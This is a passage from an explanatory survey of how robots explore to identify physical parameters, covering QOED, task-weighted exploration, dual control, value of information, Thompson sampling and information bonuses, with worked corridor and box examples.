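| Push once, then let the box slide | 292 | 100 | 50 |

The plain trace and the uncorrected objective both rank the useless plan first. Only the corrected objective gives the highest score to the plan that separates mass from friction. If QOED repeated its selection for the second plan, it would find two well-observed directions and treat both parameters as critical.

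QOED still adds up information over the critical parameters, so within that group it keeps the weakness of the plain trace.

### What QOED guarantees

Yu and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises QOED's objective collects at least a fraction

(1 − β) / (1 + η)

of the largest plain trace that any allowed policy could achieve. Here η is the ratio of the information about nuisance parameters to the information about critical ones. β measures how well the nuisance parameters can mimic the critical ones, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Both are worst cases over all allowed policies. The proof requires η to be finite, β to be below 1, and both K and N to be invertible under every allowed policy.

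These conditions exclude the pushed box, because a constant push makes β equal to 1. In data recorded from the four simulated robots, the fraction was between 0.72 and 0.998. It was 0.84 for a real robot arm and 0.95 for a real wheeled robot. These figures are encouraging, but they cover only the recorded behaviour, not every policy the robots could have followed.

The evidence for the correction is experimental, since the theorem does not explain why it helps. The theorem compares QOED with the plain trace, which did worse than QOED in the experiments, and the same proof without the correction gives a slightly better fraction, 1 / (1 + η). Yu and colleagues construct a case in which the uncorrected objective collects an arbitrarily small fraction of the plain trace. But the critical and nuisance parameters do not overlap in that case, so QOED would choose the same policy.

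### What the 35.23% and 21.98% compare

Yu and colleagues tested the three objectives on a simulated four-legged robot, humanoid, wheeled vehicle and robot hand, all with randomised physical parameters. The objectives shared the same estimation procedure and learned dynamics model. The table shows the error in predicting each robot's motion, averaged over three noise levels. The scales differ between robots, so figures are comparable only within a row.

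| Robot | Number of parameters | All parameters (plain trace) | Critical only, uncorrected | QOED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 54 | 93.4 | 60.0 | 32.9 |
| Humanoid | 119 | 43.4 | 40.1 | 36.3 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 31 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Hand | 104 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

On average, QOED's prediction error was 35.23% lower than that of the plain trace, which reflects the combined effect of selecting parameters and correcting for the rest. It was 21.98% lower than that of the uncorrected objective, which reflects the correction alone. Neither figure measures task reward or the accuracy of the parameter estimates.

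The averages also don't show how much the results differed between robots. At the two lower noise levels, the correction reduced the error by more than 50% for the four-legged robot but by less than 5% for the humanoid.

QOED's parameter estimates were clearly better only for the wheeled vehicle. For the four-legged robot at the highest noise level, the plain trace gave the most accurate parameter estimates but the least accurate predictions. Yu and colleagues explain that some parameters affect the motion much more than others. For the humanoid, QOED selected 16 of the 119 parameters, and errors in those 16 accounted for 53% of the prediction error.

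In one test, a real robot arm had to estimate the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick the one with the most friction and balance the stack. QOED succeeded in 89% of attempts, the uncorrected objective in 17% and the plain trace in 8%. A version of QOED that used a physics simulator instead of the learned model succeeded in 42%. QOED's lead is large, but the exact counts are unclear. Three stacks with six attempts each would give every method 18 attempts, and neither 42% nor 8% is a possible share of 18.

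QOED's arm first estimated mass and inertia, then friction. With the uncorrected objective, the arm did not account for friction while estimating mass, so movements such as lifting a cube to gauge its weight were less reliable.

A real wheeled robot also had to reach a goal while it had a broken wheel axle or was towing a cart full of rocks. With QOED, it spent 52.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction, compared with almost 90% with the other two objectives. This left it time to diagnose the wheel and the pull of the cart.

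QOED needs a list of physical parameters to start from, so it cannot discover an influence missing from that list. The learned model can also limit it. When Yu and colleagues used QOED as a bonus while training policies, its advantage shrank for the humanoid on rough ground because the learned model did not capture the critical parameters reliably early in training.

### Why some errors cost more than others

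The robot does not always need to separate two overlapping parameters. If its later task is to push the same box with the same 10 N, the 2 kg and 1.67 kg boxes will move identically. If the task requires a push of 20 N, the heavier box accelerates at 7.06 m/s² and the lighter one at 8.04 m/s², so mistaking one for the other causes an error.

Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, made this dependence on the task precise. They consider a robot that explores, estimates the parameters and then uses the controller that would be best if the estimate were correct. Its loss is the extra cost compared with the best controller for the true parameters. The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right and cannot be negative, so its slope there must be zero. For small errors, the loss is therefore approximately quadratic:

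loss ≈ (estimate − truth)ᵀ H (estimate − truth).

The matrix H, called the model-task Hessian, measures how much an error in each parameter, or combination of parameters, reduces performance on this task.

For example, suppose the robot has to make the sliding object stop 0.5 m along the patch, and the loss is the square of the distance by which it misses. If the robot uses an estimate μ̂, the object stops at 0.5 × μ̂/μ metres. When μ is 0.3, the loss is about 2.8 × (μ̂ − μ)². An error of 0.05 in μ̂ makes the object miss by 8 cm, and an error of 0.1 makes it miss by 17 cm, which quadruples the loss. If the floor has two other patches that the object never crosses, errors in their friction don't affect the loss, so H has zeros for them.

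Since the inverse of the information matrix limits the variances of the estimates, the best exploration for a task minimises

trace( H × information matrix⁻¹ ).

If every parameter matters equally, this is A-optimality. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the parameters that matter more.

Suppose the loss is 9 times the squared error in one parameter plus 1 times the squared error in another. A robot has 40 steps, each of which measures one of the parameters. Measuring a parameter for n steps reduces its variance to 1/n.

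| Steps on the costly / cheap parameter | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 9/20 + 1/20 = 0.50 |
| 30 / 10 | 9/30 + 1/10 = 0.40 |
| 36 / 4 | 9/36 + 1/4 = 0.50 |
| 40 / 0 | no limit |

At 30 and 10 steps, one more step on either parameter would reduce the loss by about the same amount, so the robot gains nothing by moving steps from one to the other. The best number of steps for each parameter is proportional to the square root of its weight. Dividing the steps in proportion to the weights themselves, 36 to 4, is no better than dividing them evenly.

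With two parameters, the best split can at most halve the loss of an even split. With d parameters, it can reduce the loss by up to a factor of d, which happens when only one parameter matters.

### Exploring for a known task in linear systems

H depends on the true parameters, which the robot does not know. TOPLE, an algorithm by Wagenmaker and colleagues for linear systems, therefore alternates between estimation and planning. It begins with random inputs and fits a model by least squares. It then calculates H as if the fitted model were correct, chooses periodic inputs that minimise the weighted error within an energy limit, and applies them for twice as long as before. Each round improves the estimate and the weights.

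For stable systems and smooth costs, the loss of TOPLE's final controller falls as 1/T once the number of steps T is large enough. Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that no method with the same input energy can do better by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

Random inputs are generally enough to reveal every parameter of a linear system, but they don't gather information about the parameters in the proportions the task requires. Wagenmaker and colleagues show this with a system of d identical state variables in which deviations in one variable are penalized much more than deviations in the others. Exploring to learn all the parameters equally well leads to a loss about d times as large as TOPLE's. Random noise leads to a loss about d² times as large as TOPLE's, even when its strength in each direction is optimized for the task.

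In another of the paper's examples, one state variable returns to zero slowly after a disturbance, while the others return at once. Most of the cost comes from the slow variable, because it is easy to excite and its deviations last. A robot that aims for equal accuracy everywhere spends most of its energy on the other variables, which are harder to excite, the opposite of what the task needs. TOPLE's advantage grows without limit as the slow variable takes longer to return to zero.

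Simulations with 60,000 steps showed the same pattern in both examples. TOPLE also did best in a third test, in which most of the system and the costs were random. The competing methods had an advantage in the comparison because Wagenmaker and colleagues calculated those methods' inputs from the true dynamics, while TOPLE had to learn the dynamics as it went.

### Exploring for a known task in nonlinear systems

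In a nonlinear system, the robot must also reach the states where the important parameters have an effect. Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023) illustrate this in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* with a one-dimensional state x and twelve unknown parameters. Two of the parameters describe how x and the input affect the next state everywhere. Each of the other ten sets the strength of a disturbance that acts only within 0.1 of a different point. The task is to bring x to one of these ten points and keep it there.

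The optimal controller never takes the state near the other nine points, so nine of the twelve parameters are irrelevant. Random exploration failed in this example because random inputs rarely took the state to the relevant point. The method of Mania and colleagues planned paths to all ten points, but it spread its effort over them and also failed to learn a good controller in the time available. Only exploration based on H learned a nearly optimal controller.

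The algorithm extends TOPLE by using reinforcement learning to plan exploration. After each batch of data, it calculates how much one more measurement of each kind would reduce the weighted error and uses that amount as a reward. The exploration policy learns to collect this reward in the real system, and the new data change the reward for the next batch.

In the worked case with weights 9 and 1, a step that measures a parameter earns its weight divided by n², where n is the number of steps already spent on that parameter. After 20 steps on each parameter, another step earns 0.0225 for the parameter with weight 9 and 0.0025 for the one with weight 1. After 30 steps on the first and 10 on the second, another step on either earns 0.01.

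Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this method is also optimal up to constants and logarithmic factors, given enough data. The proof assumes that the next state is linear in the unknown parameters and that some mixture of the allowed exploration policies excites every feature. The proof also relies on a planning subroutine that may be too slow to compute exactly, so the experiments used approximations.

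In simulations of a simplified drone and a car, the method needed about half as many episodes as random exploration or exploration for uniform accuracy when all methods used the same input energy. On the drone, it reached an excess cost of 10 in fewer than 20 episodes, while the others needed more than 40. Random exploration could learn all the drone's parameters, because the drone's dynamics are linear apart from a constant term for gravity. The gain there came from concentrating on the parameters that mattered.

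*Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to models in which the next state is not linear in the parameters. Such a model can describe an obstacle whose position is unknown, while the earlier models can only describe an unknown strength at a known position. The paper's algorithm, ALCOI, runs an initial exploration policy for a fraction of its episodes to get a rough estimate of the parameters. It uses that estimate to calculate H and the Fisher information, finds the exploration policy that minimises the weighted error, and mixes it with the initial policy for the remaining episodes.

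One test of ALCOI simulates a point moving in a plane with four sources of repulsion at unknown positions. The point has to stay half a unit from one source, where the other three have practically no effect. Over 100 simulated runs, ALCOI's controller had a lower excess cost than the alternatives at every stage. Random inputs did not bring the point near that source. An A-optimal version of ALCOI reached it but also spent effort on locating the other three.

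ALCOI's guarantee requires the parameters to be identifiable under the initial policy, meaning that a model that predicts well must also have nearly correct parameters. The constant push on the box violates this assumption, because the wrong mass and friction can predict the motion perfectly. Lee and colleagues also assume that some allowed policy gives an information matrix without a zero eigenvalue. Their guarantee, like that of Mania and colleagues, therefore covers only agents that can already detect every parameter, at least weakly.

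The quadratic formula holds only near the true parameter values and only for smooth choices. Early estimates may be far off and give H the wrong weights, so Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023) add a small amount of uniform exploration as a safeguard. The robot in the corridor, however, has to choose between two routes. Small errors in its belief usually don't reduce its score, but an error that moves its belief across 0.6 can send it down the wrong route and lose it several points at once, a jump that a matrix of weights cannot describe.

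### When the task is not known yet

Exploring for one task is risky if the robot might get another. In the worked case, suppose the robot divides its steps 30 to 10, but then gets a task in which the weights are 1 and 9 instead of 9 and 1. Its loss is 1/30 + 9/10 = 0.93, while an even split gives 0.50 in both tasks. If the two tasks are equally likely, the average weights are 5 and 5, so the even split is the best plan and broad identification is the better aim. Similarly, Sukhija and colleagues found that a learner that had explored for a single task did much worse than OPAX on new ones.

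Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study a robot that has to prepare for unknown tasks after part of it may have changed. If a motor weakens but the current task never uses it, the task data have exactly the same distribution as if the motor were fine, so passive learning can never reveal the fault. A later task may depend on that motor, when there may be little time left for tests, so the robot gets a limited number of test movements before it learns what the next task will be.

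The robot uses the first part of its budget to find out which motor, if any, has changed. Each test movement exercises one motor. The robot compares the motor's response with what it would expect from a healthy motor and from one with a standard fault, then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which motor has changed. It chooses the test that most reduces the risk for future tasks per unit of cost.

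It uses the second part of the budget to measure how much strength the motor has left. Let g be the motor's effectiveness, where 1 is full strength. The robot can compensate by multiplying its commands by a factor c, and the best factor is the mean of g divided by the mean of g². The expected squared error that remains is

1 − (mean of g)² / (mean of g²).

If g is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, the best factor for scaling the commands is 1.2 and the remaining error is 0.1. If the robot knew that g was 0.5, it would double its commands and the error would be 0. For each motor, the robot multiplies the remaining error by the motor's importance across the possible future tasks and divides the result by the resources the test uses. It then tests the motor with the highest score. Broad identification can therefore still use weights, but the weights come from a distribution of tasks instead of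 a single task.

The responses in the first part also contain some information about the strength of the fault, which Nguyen and Huynh use as a starting point for the second part. They keep this information out of the belief about the fault's location, and prove that a wrong model of the strength cannot change that belief or the choice of tests in the first part. Without this separation, an error about how weak a motor is could lead the robot to identify the wrong motor as faulty.

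When the tests are over, the robot calculates for each possible task a return that it expects to exceed with a chosen probability 1 − α:

lower limit = predicted mean − √((1 − α)/α) × predicted standard deviation.

If the robot predicts a return of 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and α is 10%, the lower limit is 10 − 3 = 7. The robot attempts the task if this limit is high enough and otherwise switches to a safe fallback policy. The formula is cautious because it holds for any shape of distribution, but it is valid only if the predicted mean and standard deviation are accurate. The method also assumes that at most one motor has changed, so it does not cover a robot with two weak motors.

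## What a detour for information costs and returns

Most of the methods described so far let the robot explore first and earn rewards afterwards. But a working robot often has no separate test period. It delivers nothing while it walks to a test strip and pushes against it, so it has to decide whether the information is worth the delay.

In the corridor, a robot that must choose its route at once takes the long one and receives a reward of 6. If it pushes on the strip first, the push succeeds half the time. After a success, the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to good grip and takes the short route, which gives an average reward of 9. After a failure, it takes the long route for 6. Its expected reward after the push is therefore 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5. The value of information is the expected reward with an observation minus the expected reward without it, which here is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5.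 The detour is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than that.

A robot that knew the grip would earn 10 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 8. Testing the floor therefore can't be worth more than 2 on a single trip, and one push provides 1.5 of that.

The length of the detour depends on where the strip is. If both routes start at cell 0, the detour takes 21 actions (ten steps out, one push and ten steps back), and it is worthwhile if the penalty per action is less than about 0.07. Discounting can also make the detour not worthwhile, even with no penalty per action. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 7.5 that arrives 21 steps later is worth 6.07 now, barely more than 6. With a factor of 0.98, it is worth only 4.9.

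Twenty random steps take about as long as the detour but are worth far less. They reach the strip only 5.3% of the time, so they would be worth at most 0.053 × 2 = 0.11 even if every visit fully revealed the grip.

The value of a further push depends on the result of the first. After a success, another push fails with probability 0.18. A failure would return the belief to 0.5, where the long route is worth 1 more than the short one, so the robot would switch to the long route. The push is therefore worth 0.18. After a failure, one more push is worth nothing, because the robot will take the long route whether it succeeds or fails. Two more pushes are worth 0.27, however, because two successes in a row would raise the belief from 0.1 to 0.9 and make the short route better. A robot that evaluates only one push at a time would miss the value of pushing twice.

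### When the robot makes the trip again

If the grip stays the same for a second trip, the robot can use the information twice. It can also learn the grip by taking the short route, because the reward reveals it.

Over two trips, a robot that always takes the long route earns 12. If it tries the short route first, it earns 5 on average on the first trip and then knows the grip, so it averages 8 on the second, or 13 in total. If it pushes on the strip first, it averages 15.3 minus the reward lost to the detour. After a failed push, it takes the long route twice and earns 12. After a successful push, it takes the short route and averages 9 on the first trip, then 9.6 on the second because by then it knows the grip.

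| Trips | Always the long route | Short route first | One push first, before the cost of the detour | Most the detour may cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 37 | 38.7 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 78 | 101 | 101.1 | 0.1 |
| 14 | 84 | 109 | 109 | 0 |

A single push is worth most when the robot has two trips to make. With many trips ahead, trying the short route is itself a good experiment. With fourteen or more, the robot should try it even after a failed push, so the push doesn't affect its choice. A robot that could push until it was nearly certain would still gain up to 3 compared with trying the short route, because it would avoid a 50% chance of losing 6 on the first trip.

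### Steering and investigating with the same action

Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem in 1960 and called it dual control, because the controller has to use the same actions to steer the system and investigate it. Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary adaptive control learns only from past observations, while a dual controller also takes into account the observations its actions will produce.

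They illustrate it with a system that has one state and one unknown parameter b, the effect of the input:

next x = x + b × u + noise.

Suppose a controller is meant to keep x near zero, and its penalty is the square of the next x plus the square of its input u. A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its estimate of b were exactly right. If x is 2 and the estimate is 1, it chooses u = −1. This is risky when the estimate is poor. If the variance of the belief about b is 1,000, then, ignoring the noise, the expected square of the next x is 1,001, compared with 4 if u were 0.

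A cautious controller averages the cost over its belief, which gives

u = −(mean of b) × x / (1 + (mean of b)² + variance of b).

The agent applies smaller inputs when it is more uncertain. The table shows the inputs and the variance remaining after one observation, with a noise variance of 0.1.

| Variance of b before | Certainty-equivalent input | Variance after | Cautious input | Variance after |
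|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.17 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.002 | 962 |

In the second row, the cautious controller hardly acts, so it hardly learns and stays just as cautious at the next step. Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. The cautious formula is still optimal at the last step, because information gained then can't improve any later action.

When two steps remain, the best first input depends partly on how much a better estimate of the dynamics would improve the second. Klenske and Hennig computed the two-step cost by sampling and found its lowest points on either side of zero input, so the best controller deliberately nudges the system to learn how it responds.

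In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse made the idea precise with the term dual effect. According to *Foundations of Value of Information* (2024), a control has no dual effect if past inputs do not change the expected future uncertainty. For example, when a driver in thick fog knows how the car responds, steering moves the car but does not make the readings of its position more accurate. When the driver does not know how the tyres grip, braking harder gives a better measurement of the grip, so the control has a dual effect.

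Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that, in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) reports that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the "only if" half and gave a counterexample, so certainty equivalence can be optimal even when an input affects what the controller learns.

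The information gained from a detour may be useless. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a controller that observes y = θu + noise. If the noise has variance 1, an input u reduces the variance P of the belief about θ to P / (1 + Pu²), so the input always affects the controller's uncertainty (a dual effect). But if the expected future cost is m² + P, where m is the mean of the belief, the controller has no reason to explore. A measurement that lowers P by some amount also moves m at random, which raises the average of m² by the same amount, so the expected future cost is the same for every input.

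m² + P is the average of θ² under the belief. Wang and colleagues prove, under some regularity conditions, that information has no effect on the expected future cost exactly when that cost is the average, under the belief, of some function of θ alone. Similarly, a push in the corridor is useless if the long route is worth 11.

### Planning with the belief as part of the state

The exact way to weigh learning against earning is to solve the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the belief is part of the state. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) refers to Martin (1967) and Duff (2002) for this formulation. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it, the value of being in state s with belief b is

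V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′) ].

P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of the next state averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen s′. The equation contains no bonus for information, so a better belief has value only because it leads to better actions later.

In the corridor, suppose each action subtracts 0.05 from the return and the robot may push only once. At the strip, before the push, the robot's expected return is 7.5 minus 0.55 for the push and the ten steps back, or 6.95. This value falls by 0.05 for each cell farther from the strip, reaching 6.45 at cell 0. That is more than the 6 the robot would get by taking the long route at once, so it sets out for the strip, although the first ten steps reveal nothing.

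This calculation is easy because the corridor has only one unknown with two possible values. Since successes and failures cancel, the belief depends only on how many more successes than failures the robot has seen. With ten test strips, each with its own grip, the planner must track ten such differences. If each can range from −5 to 5, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combinations for every cell, and each further strip multiplies that number by 11.

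Continuous parameters cause another difficulty. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the best second input is a ratio of polynomials in the first input, the noise and the unknown b. Its average cost has no closed form, and the expressions become more complicated with each added step. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), exact planning with beliefs about a hidden state is, in general, PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Over an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case. A hidden parameter that never changes is a special case and can be easier, as the corridor shows, but exact solutions remain rare in practice.

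Researchers therefore approximate the calculation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* simulates a sample of possible futures instead of all of them. Klenske and Hennig revived a method from 1973 that first plans a path as if the current estimates were right. Around that path, it approximates how much the remaining uncertainty will worsen control and how future observations will reduce that uncertainty. It repeats the calculation for different values of the next input and applies the best one.

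### Acting on one guess

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids planning over beliefs. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one parameter value from its belief, acts as if that value were correct for the whole episode, and then updates the belief. The probability that it chooses a policy therefore equals the probability, under its belief, that the policy is the best.

In the corridor, the robot guesses half the time that the grip is good and takes the short route, which earns 5 on average. The rest of the time it guesses that the grip is poor and takes the long route, which earns 6. Its first trip therefore earns 5.5 on average, less than the 6 earned by a robot that does not explore. It never visits the strip to test the grip, because it plans as if its guess were correct, and a robot that is sure of the grip does not need a test. It should take the short route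 straight away if the grip is good and the long route if it is poor.

The robot can still learn when acting on a wrong guess exposes the error. If it guesses good grip, takes the short route and earns 0, it knows that the grip is poor. If it guesses poor grip, it takes the long route and learns nothing, but it draws a new guess on the next trip. Over two trips it earns 12.25 on average, slightly more than a robot that always takes the long route. Over five trips it earns 35.2, compared with 30. If the reward from the short route did not depend on grip until much later, the robot would not get this feedback.

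*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how much reward Thompson sampling can lose. One of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but the agent does not know which is which. An extra action never earns more than ½, but its reward reveals the right one. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action because it is not the best under any guess, so it tries the others one by one. With 100 actions, it picks a wrong one 49.5 times on average before finding the right one, while an agent that starts with the revealing action gives up less than one unit of reward in total.

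How often the agent draws a new guess also matters. The tutorial describes a chain of states extending N steps to the left and right of the start, with a prize at one end or the other. If the agent draws a new guess at every step, it moves like a random walker, and with N = 10 its chance of reaching the prize in a ten-step episode is 1 in 1,024. If it keeps one guess for the whole episode, it walks straight to one end and learns where the prize is.

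Thompson sampling also does not account for how much time is left. The tutorial gives the example of a gambler with fewer plays than slot-machine arms. He should settle for a good arm once he finds one, but Thompson sampling keeps trying others.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose an alternative that takes information into account directly. Each action has an expected regret, the reward it gives up compared with the best action, and an expected information gain about which action is best. Their method chooses actions to minimise

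(expected regret)² / information gain.

With 100 actions, the revealing action has a ratio of about 0.14 and each of the others has a ratio of about 12, so the agent takes the revealing action immediately. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that when an agent benefits from deliberately seeking information, information-directed sampling often does better than Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically.

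The method can handle the corridor if each complete plan for a trip counts as one action. Suppose the detour lowers the reward by 1. The plan to push first then earns 6.5 on average, which is 1.5 less than a robot that knew the grip would earn. The push, together with what the short route may reveal afterwards, provides 0.77 bits, so the ratio of the squared shortfall to the information is 1.5² / 0.77 = 2.9. The short route has a ratio of 3² / 1 = 9, and the long route has an infinite ratio because it provides no information. Pushing first has the lowest ratio, so the robot makes the detour. It would still do so if the detour lowered the reward by 2, which would raise the ratio to 8.2. On a single trip that would be a mistake, because the information from the detour raises the average reward by only 1.5. Like Thompson sampling, this rule does not depend on how many trips remain.

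### Adding a bonus for information

A common shortcut is to add a bonus for information to the task's objective. Palafox and colleagues use the form

total cost = task cost − λ × information,

where λ is a weight chosen by the designer. With λ = 0 the agent learns passively.

The weight sets how much reward a unit of information is worth, but the right weight varies with the situation. If the planner keeps the belief fixed while it plans, as the usual information formula assumes, it ignores the possibility that a push could lead to a better route, so the bonus has to account for that entire benefit. The table shows the value of one bit of information in the corridor.

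| Observation | Information (bits) | Worth | Worth per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First push, one trip | 0.53 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| First push, two trips | 0.53 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Another push after a success, one trip | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Another push after a failure, one trip | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| First push, long route worth 11, one trip | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 2.8, the robot would make the right decision about the first push on a single trip. But after a failure, it would give up as much as 0.6 in reward for another push, even though that push is worthless.

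Palafox and colleagues tested the shortcut in four simulations. In each, the agent planned by sampling many action sequences and replanned after every observation.

- **Double integrator.** An agent accelerates in a plane to reach a goal without knowing the 24 numbers in its linear equations of motion.
- **Pendulum.** The agent makes a pendulum follow a target angle without knowing its damping or moment of inertia.
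- **Linear pursuit.** An evader runs from a pursuer. It knows how both can move but not what costs the pursuer is minimising, and these determine how the pursuer reacts.
- **Nonlinear pursuit.** The pursuer moves more like a car and plans ahead. The evader does not know one number, the weight the pursuer puts on getting close.

In all four simulations, raising λ reduced the error in the estimated parameters and improved predictions on new data, compared with random actions and passive learning. The agents always had the correct form of model and only had to find its parameters. Palafox and colleagues aimed to confirm a pattern that earlier work already supported. They measured learning, but did not measure how much task performance the agents gave up to get the extra information.

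In the nonlinear pursuit game, passive learning beat random actions. Palafox and colleagues conjecture that the states good for the task lay in the same region as the informative ones, so the evader gathered useful data just by running away. The same would happen in the corridor if the test strip lay across the long route. The robot would cross it on every trip and would only need to push.

Klenske and Hennig compared their approximate dual controller with a fixed bonus for any reduction in parameter uncertainty. The table gives the average cost over 50 simulated runs, where lower is better.

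| Controller | Two-step system | Cart with a free period | One useful parameter of two | Parameters that may drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the parameters | 0.67 | 1.75 | 7.15 | 0.66 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 0.84 | 2.49 | 15.72 | 1.76 |
| Certainty-equivalent with bonus | 0.99 | 2.64 | 20.88 | 84.91 |
| Approximate dual control | 0.77 | 1.96 | 14.33 | 1.62 |

In every test, the controller with the bonus did worse than the one that did not explore. A smaller weight on the bonus could have prevented this, because the two controllers are the same when the weight is zero, but a constant weight cannot vary exploration over time. In the second test, a cart had to stay still at first, then had a few steps in which its position did not matter, and then had to follow a demanding path. The controller with the bonus explored continuously, which hurt its performance while the cart had to stay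 still. The dual controller waited to explore until the cart's position did not matter.

In the third test, the cart's later path depended on only one of two unknown parameters. The dual controller learned that one, while the controller with the bonus sometimes sent the cart to learn the other. In the fourth, the controllers assumed that the parameters could drift. The controller with the bonus kept going back to check a parameter it no longer needed, at high cost.

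The dual controller clearly outperforms the certainty-equivalent one only for the cart with a free period. In the other tests, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The dual controller also needs far more computation, which Klenske and Hennig see as the main obstacle for larger systems.

### How a fixed weight can lock an agent out

A fixed weight can also fail in the long run, even when the agent makes the same trip thousands of times. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves this for environments with a finite number of states. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent scores actions by their expected reward plus the information they should yield. The paper compares this approach with methods that add a confidence width to an action's estimated value, to allow for how far the estimate could be too low.

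Information gain shrinks faster than the error it is supposed to compensate for. After N tries of an action, the information from one more try is proportional to 1/N, while the typical error in the action's estimated value is proportional to 1/√N. For a route that succeeds half the time, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Tries | Typical error in the estimated success rate | Information from one more try (nats) |
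|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Suppose this route gives a reward of 1 when it succeeds, for an average of 0.5, and another route always gives 0.45. An agent has tried the uncertain route 100 times and succeeded only 42 times. The chance of 42 or fewer successes is about 7%. With a weight of 1, the agent scores the uncertain route at 0.42 + 0.005 = 0.425 and takes the other. The other route reveals nothing about the first, so the score stays at 0.425 and the agent never goes back. A weight of 10 would raise the score to 0.47, and the agent would try the uncertain route again. But after 10,000 tries, the same weight would give a bonus of only 0.0005, a tenth of the typical error.

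Kandemir and Çelikok show that for any fixed weight, there is an environment with four states and two actions in which the agent has at least a 1/24 probability of taking the best action only a limited number of times. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Regret also grows this way for active inference agents that choose actions at random, favouring those with higher scores, because they never stop taking bad actions.

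Taking the square root of the information gain fixes the mismatch. In the example, √0.005 is about 0.07, which raises the uncertain route's score to 0.49, so the agent tries it again. The full method multiplies the square root by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor. Its regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps. With a power smaller than one half, the bonus would shrink too slowly and the agent would explore for too long.

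Lock-out is a failure if an agent must do well in every possible environment. An agent that maximises its average reward over its prior may accept a small risk of lock-out, because rechecking every disappointing action also reduces its reward. Kandemir and Çelikok cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that a bonus proportional to 1/N keeps an agent close to the Bayes-optimal policy, although no bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment. Their agents also learn each transition separately. When a single hidden parameter governs many places, an agent that has given up on one route may still learn about that route from another.

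The repaired bonus has no advantage over counting visits if the reward function stays the same. Bayes-UCBVI takes its confidence widths from the agent's belief about the value of an action, and its regret bound is better than the repaired bonus's by up to a factor of the square root of the number of possible next states. The information-based width accounts for errors in all the transition probabilities, but the agent only needs to know their effect on one value.

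Guarding against every possible goal helps when the agent's goals depend on its own data. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 outcomes with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. Its estimate of each probability is off by about 0.001. If a goal chosen in advance gives a reward of 1 for 50 of the outcomes, most of these errors cancel, and the estimated value is off by about 0.005. If the goal instead rewards exactly the outcomes the agent has underestimated, the errors add up to about 0.04, eight times as much.

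Bayes-UCBVI's widths are accurate for any goal fixed in advance but too narrow for a goal chosen in this way, and its regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. With a prior that treats all next states alike, the square-root method's regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. In the hardest cases that Kandemir and Çelikok construct, this regret is larger than with a fixed goal by a factor of about √S, where S is the number of states. They prove that no agent can avoid this factor there unless it uses past goals as evidence about the environment. Older methods that bound the error in all the transition probabilities at once offer similar protection, so the square-root method's advantage is over widths designed for one value function. This advantage could matter for a robot that chooses its own practice tasks from what it has already seen.

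## Learning how to explore from many training environments

A robot can rarely calculate exactly when a detour for information is worthwhile. Meta-reinforcement learning does most of that work during training. The agent practises in many simulated environments with different hidden parameters, and has to identify which kind it is in each time. If the training succeeds, the agent will have learned what to test first on a new floor.

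Unlike a policy from domain randomisation, a meta-trained agent changes its behaviour as it gathers evidence. Hoppmann and Scholz describe this as learning on two levels. The outer level learns what many environments have in common, and the inner level uses a small amount of data to adapt to one of them. Researchers then test the agent in environments it did not train in.

### A recurrent policy trained end to end

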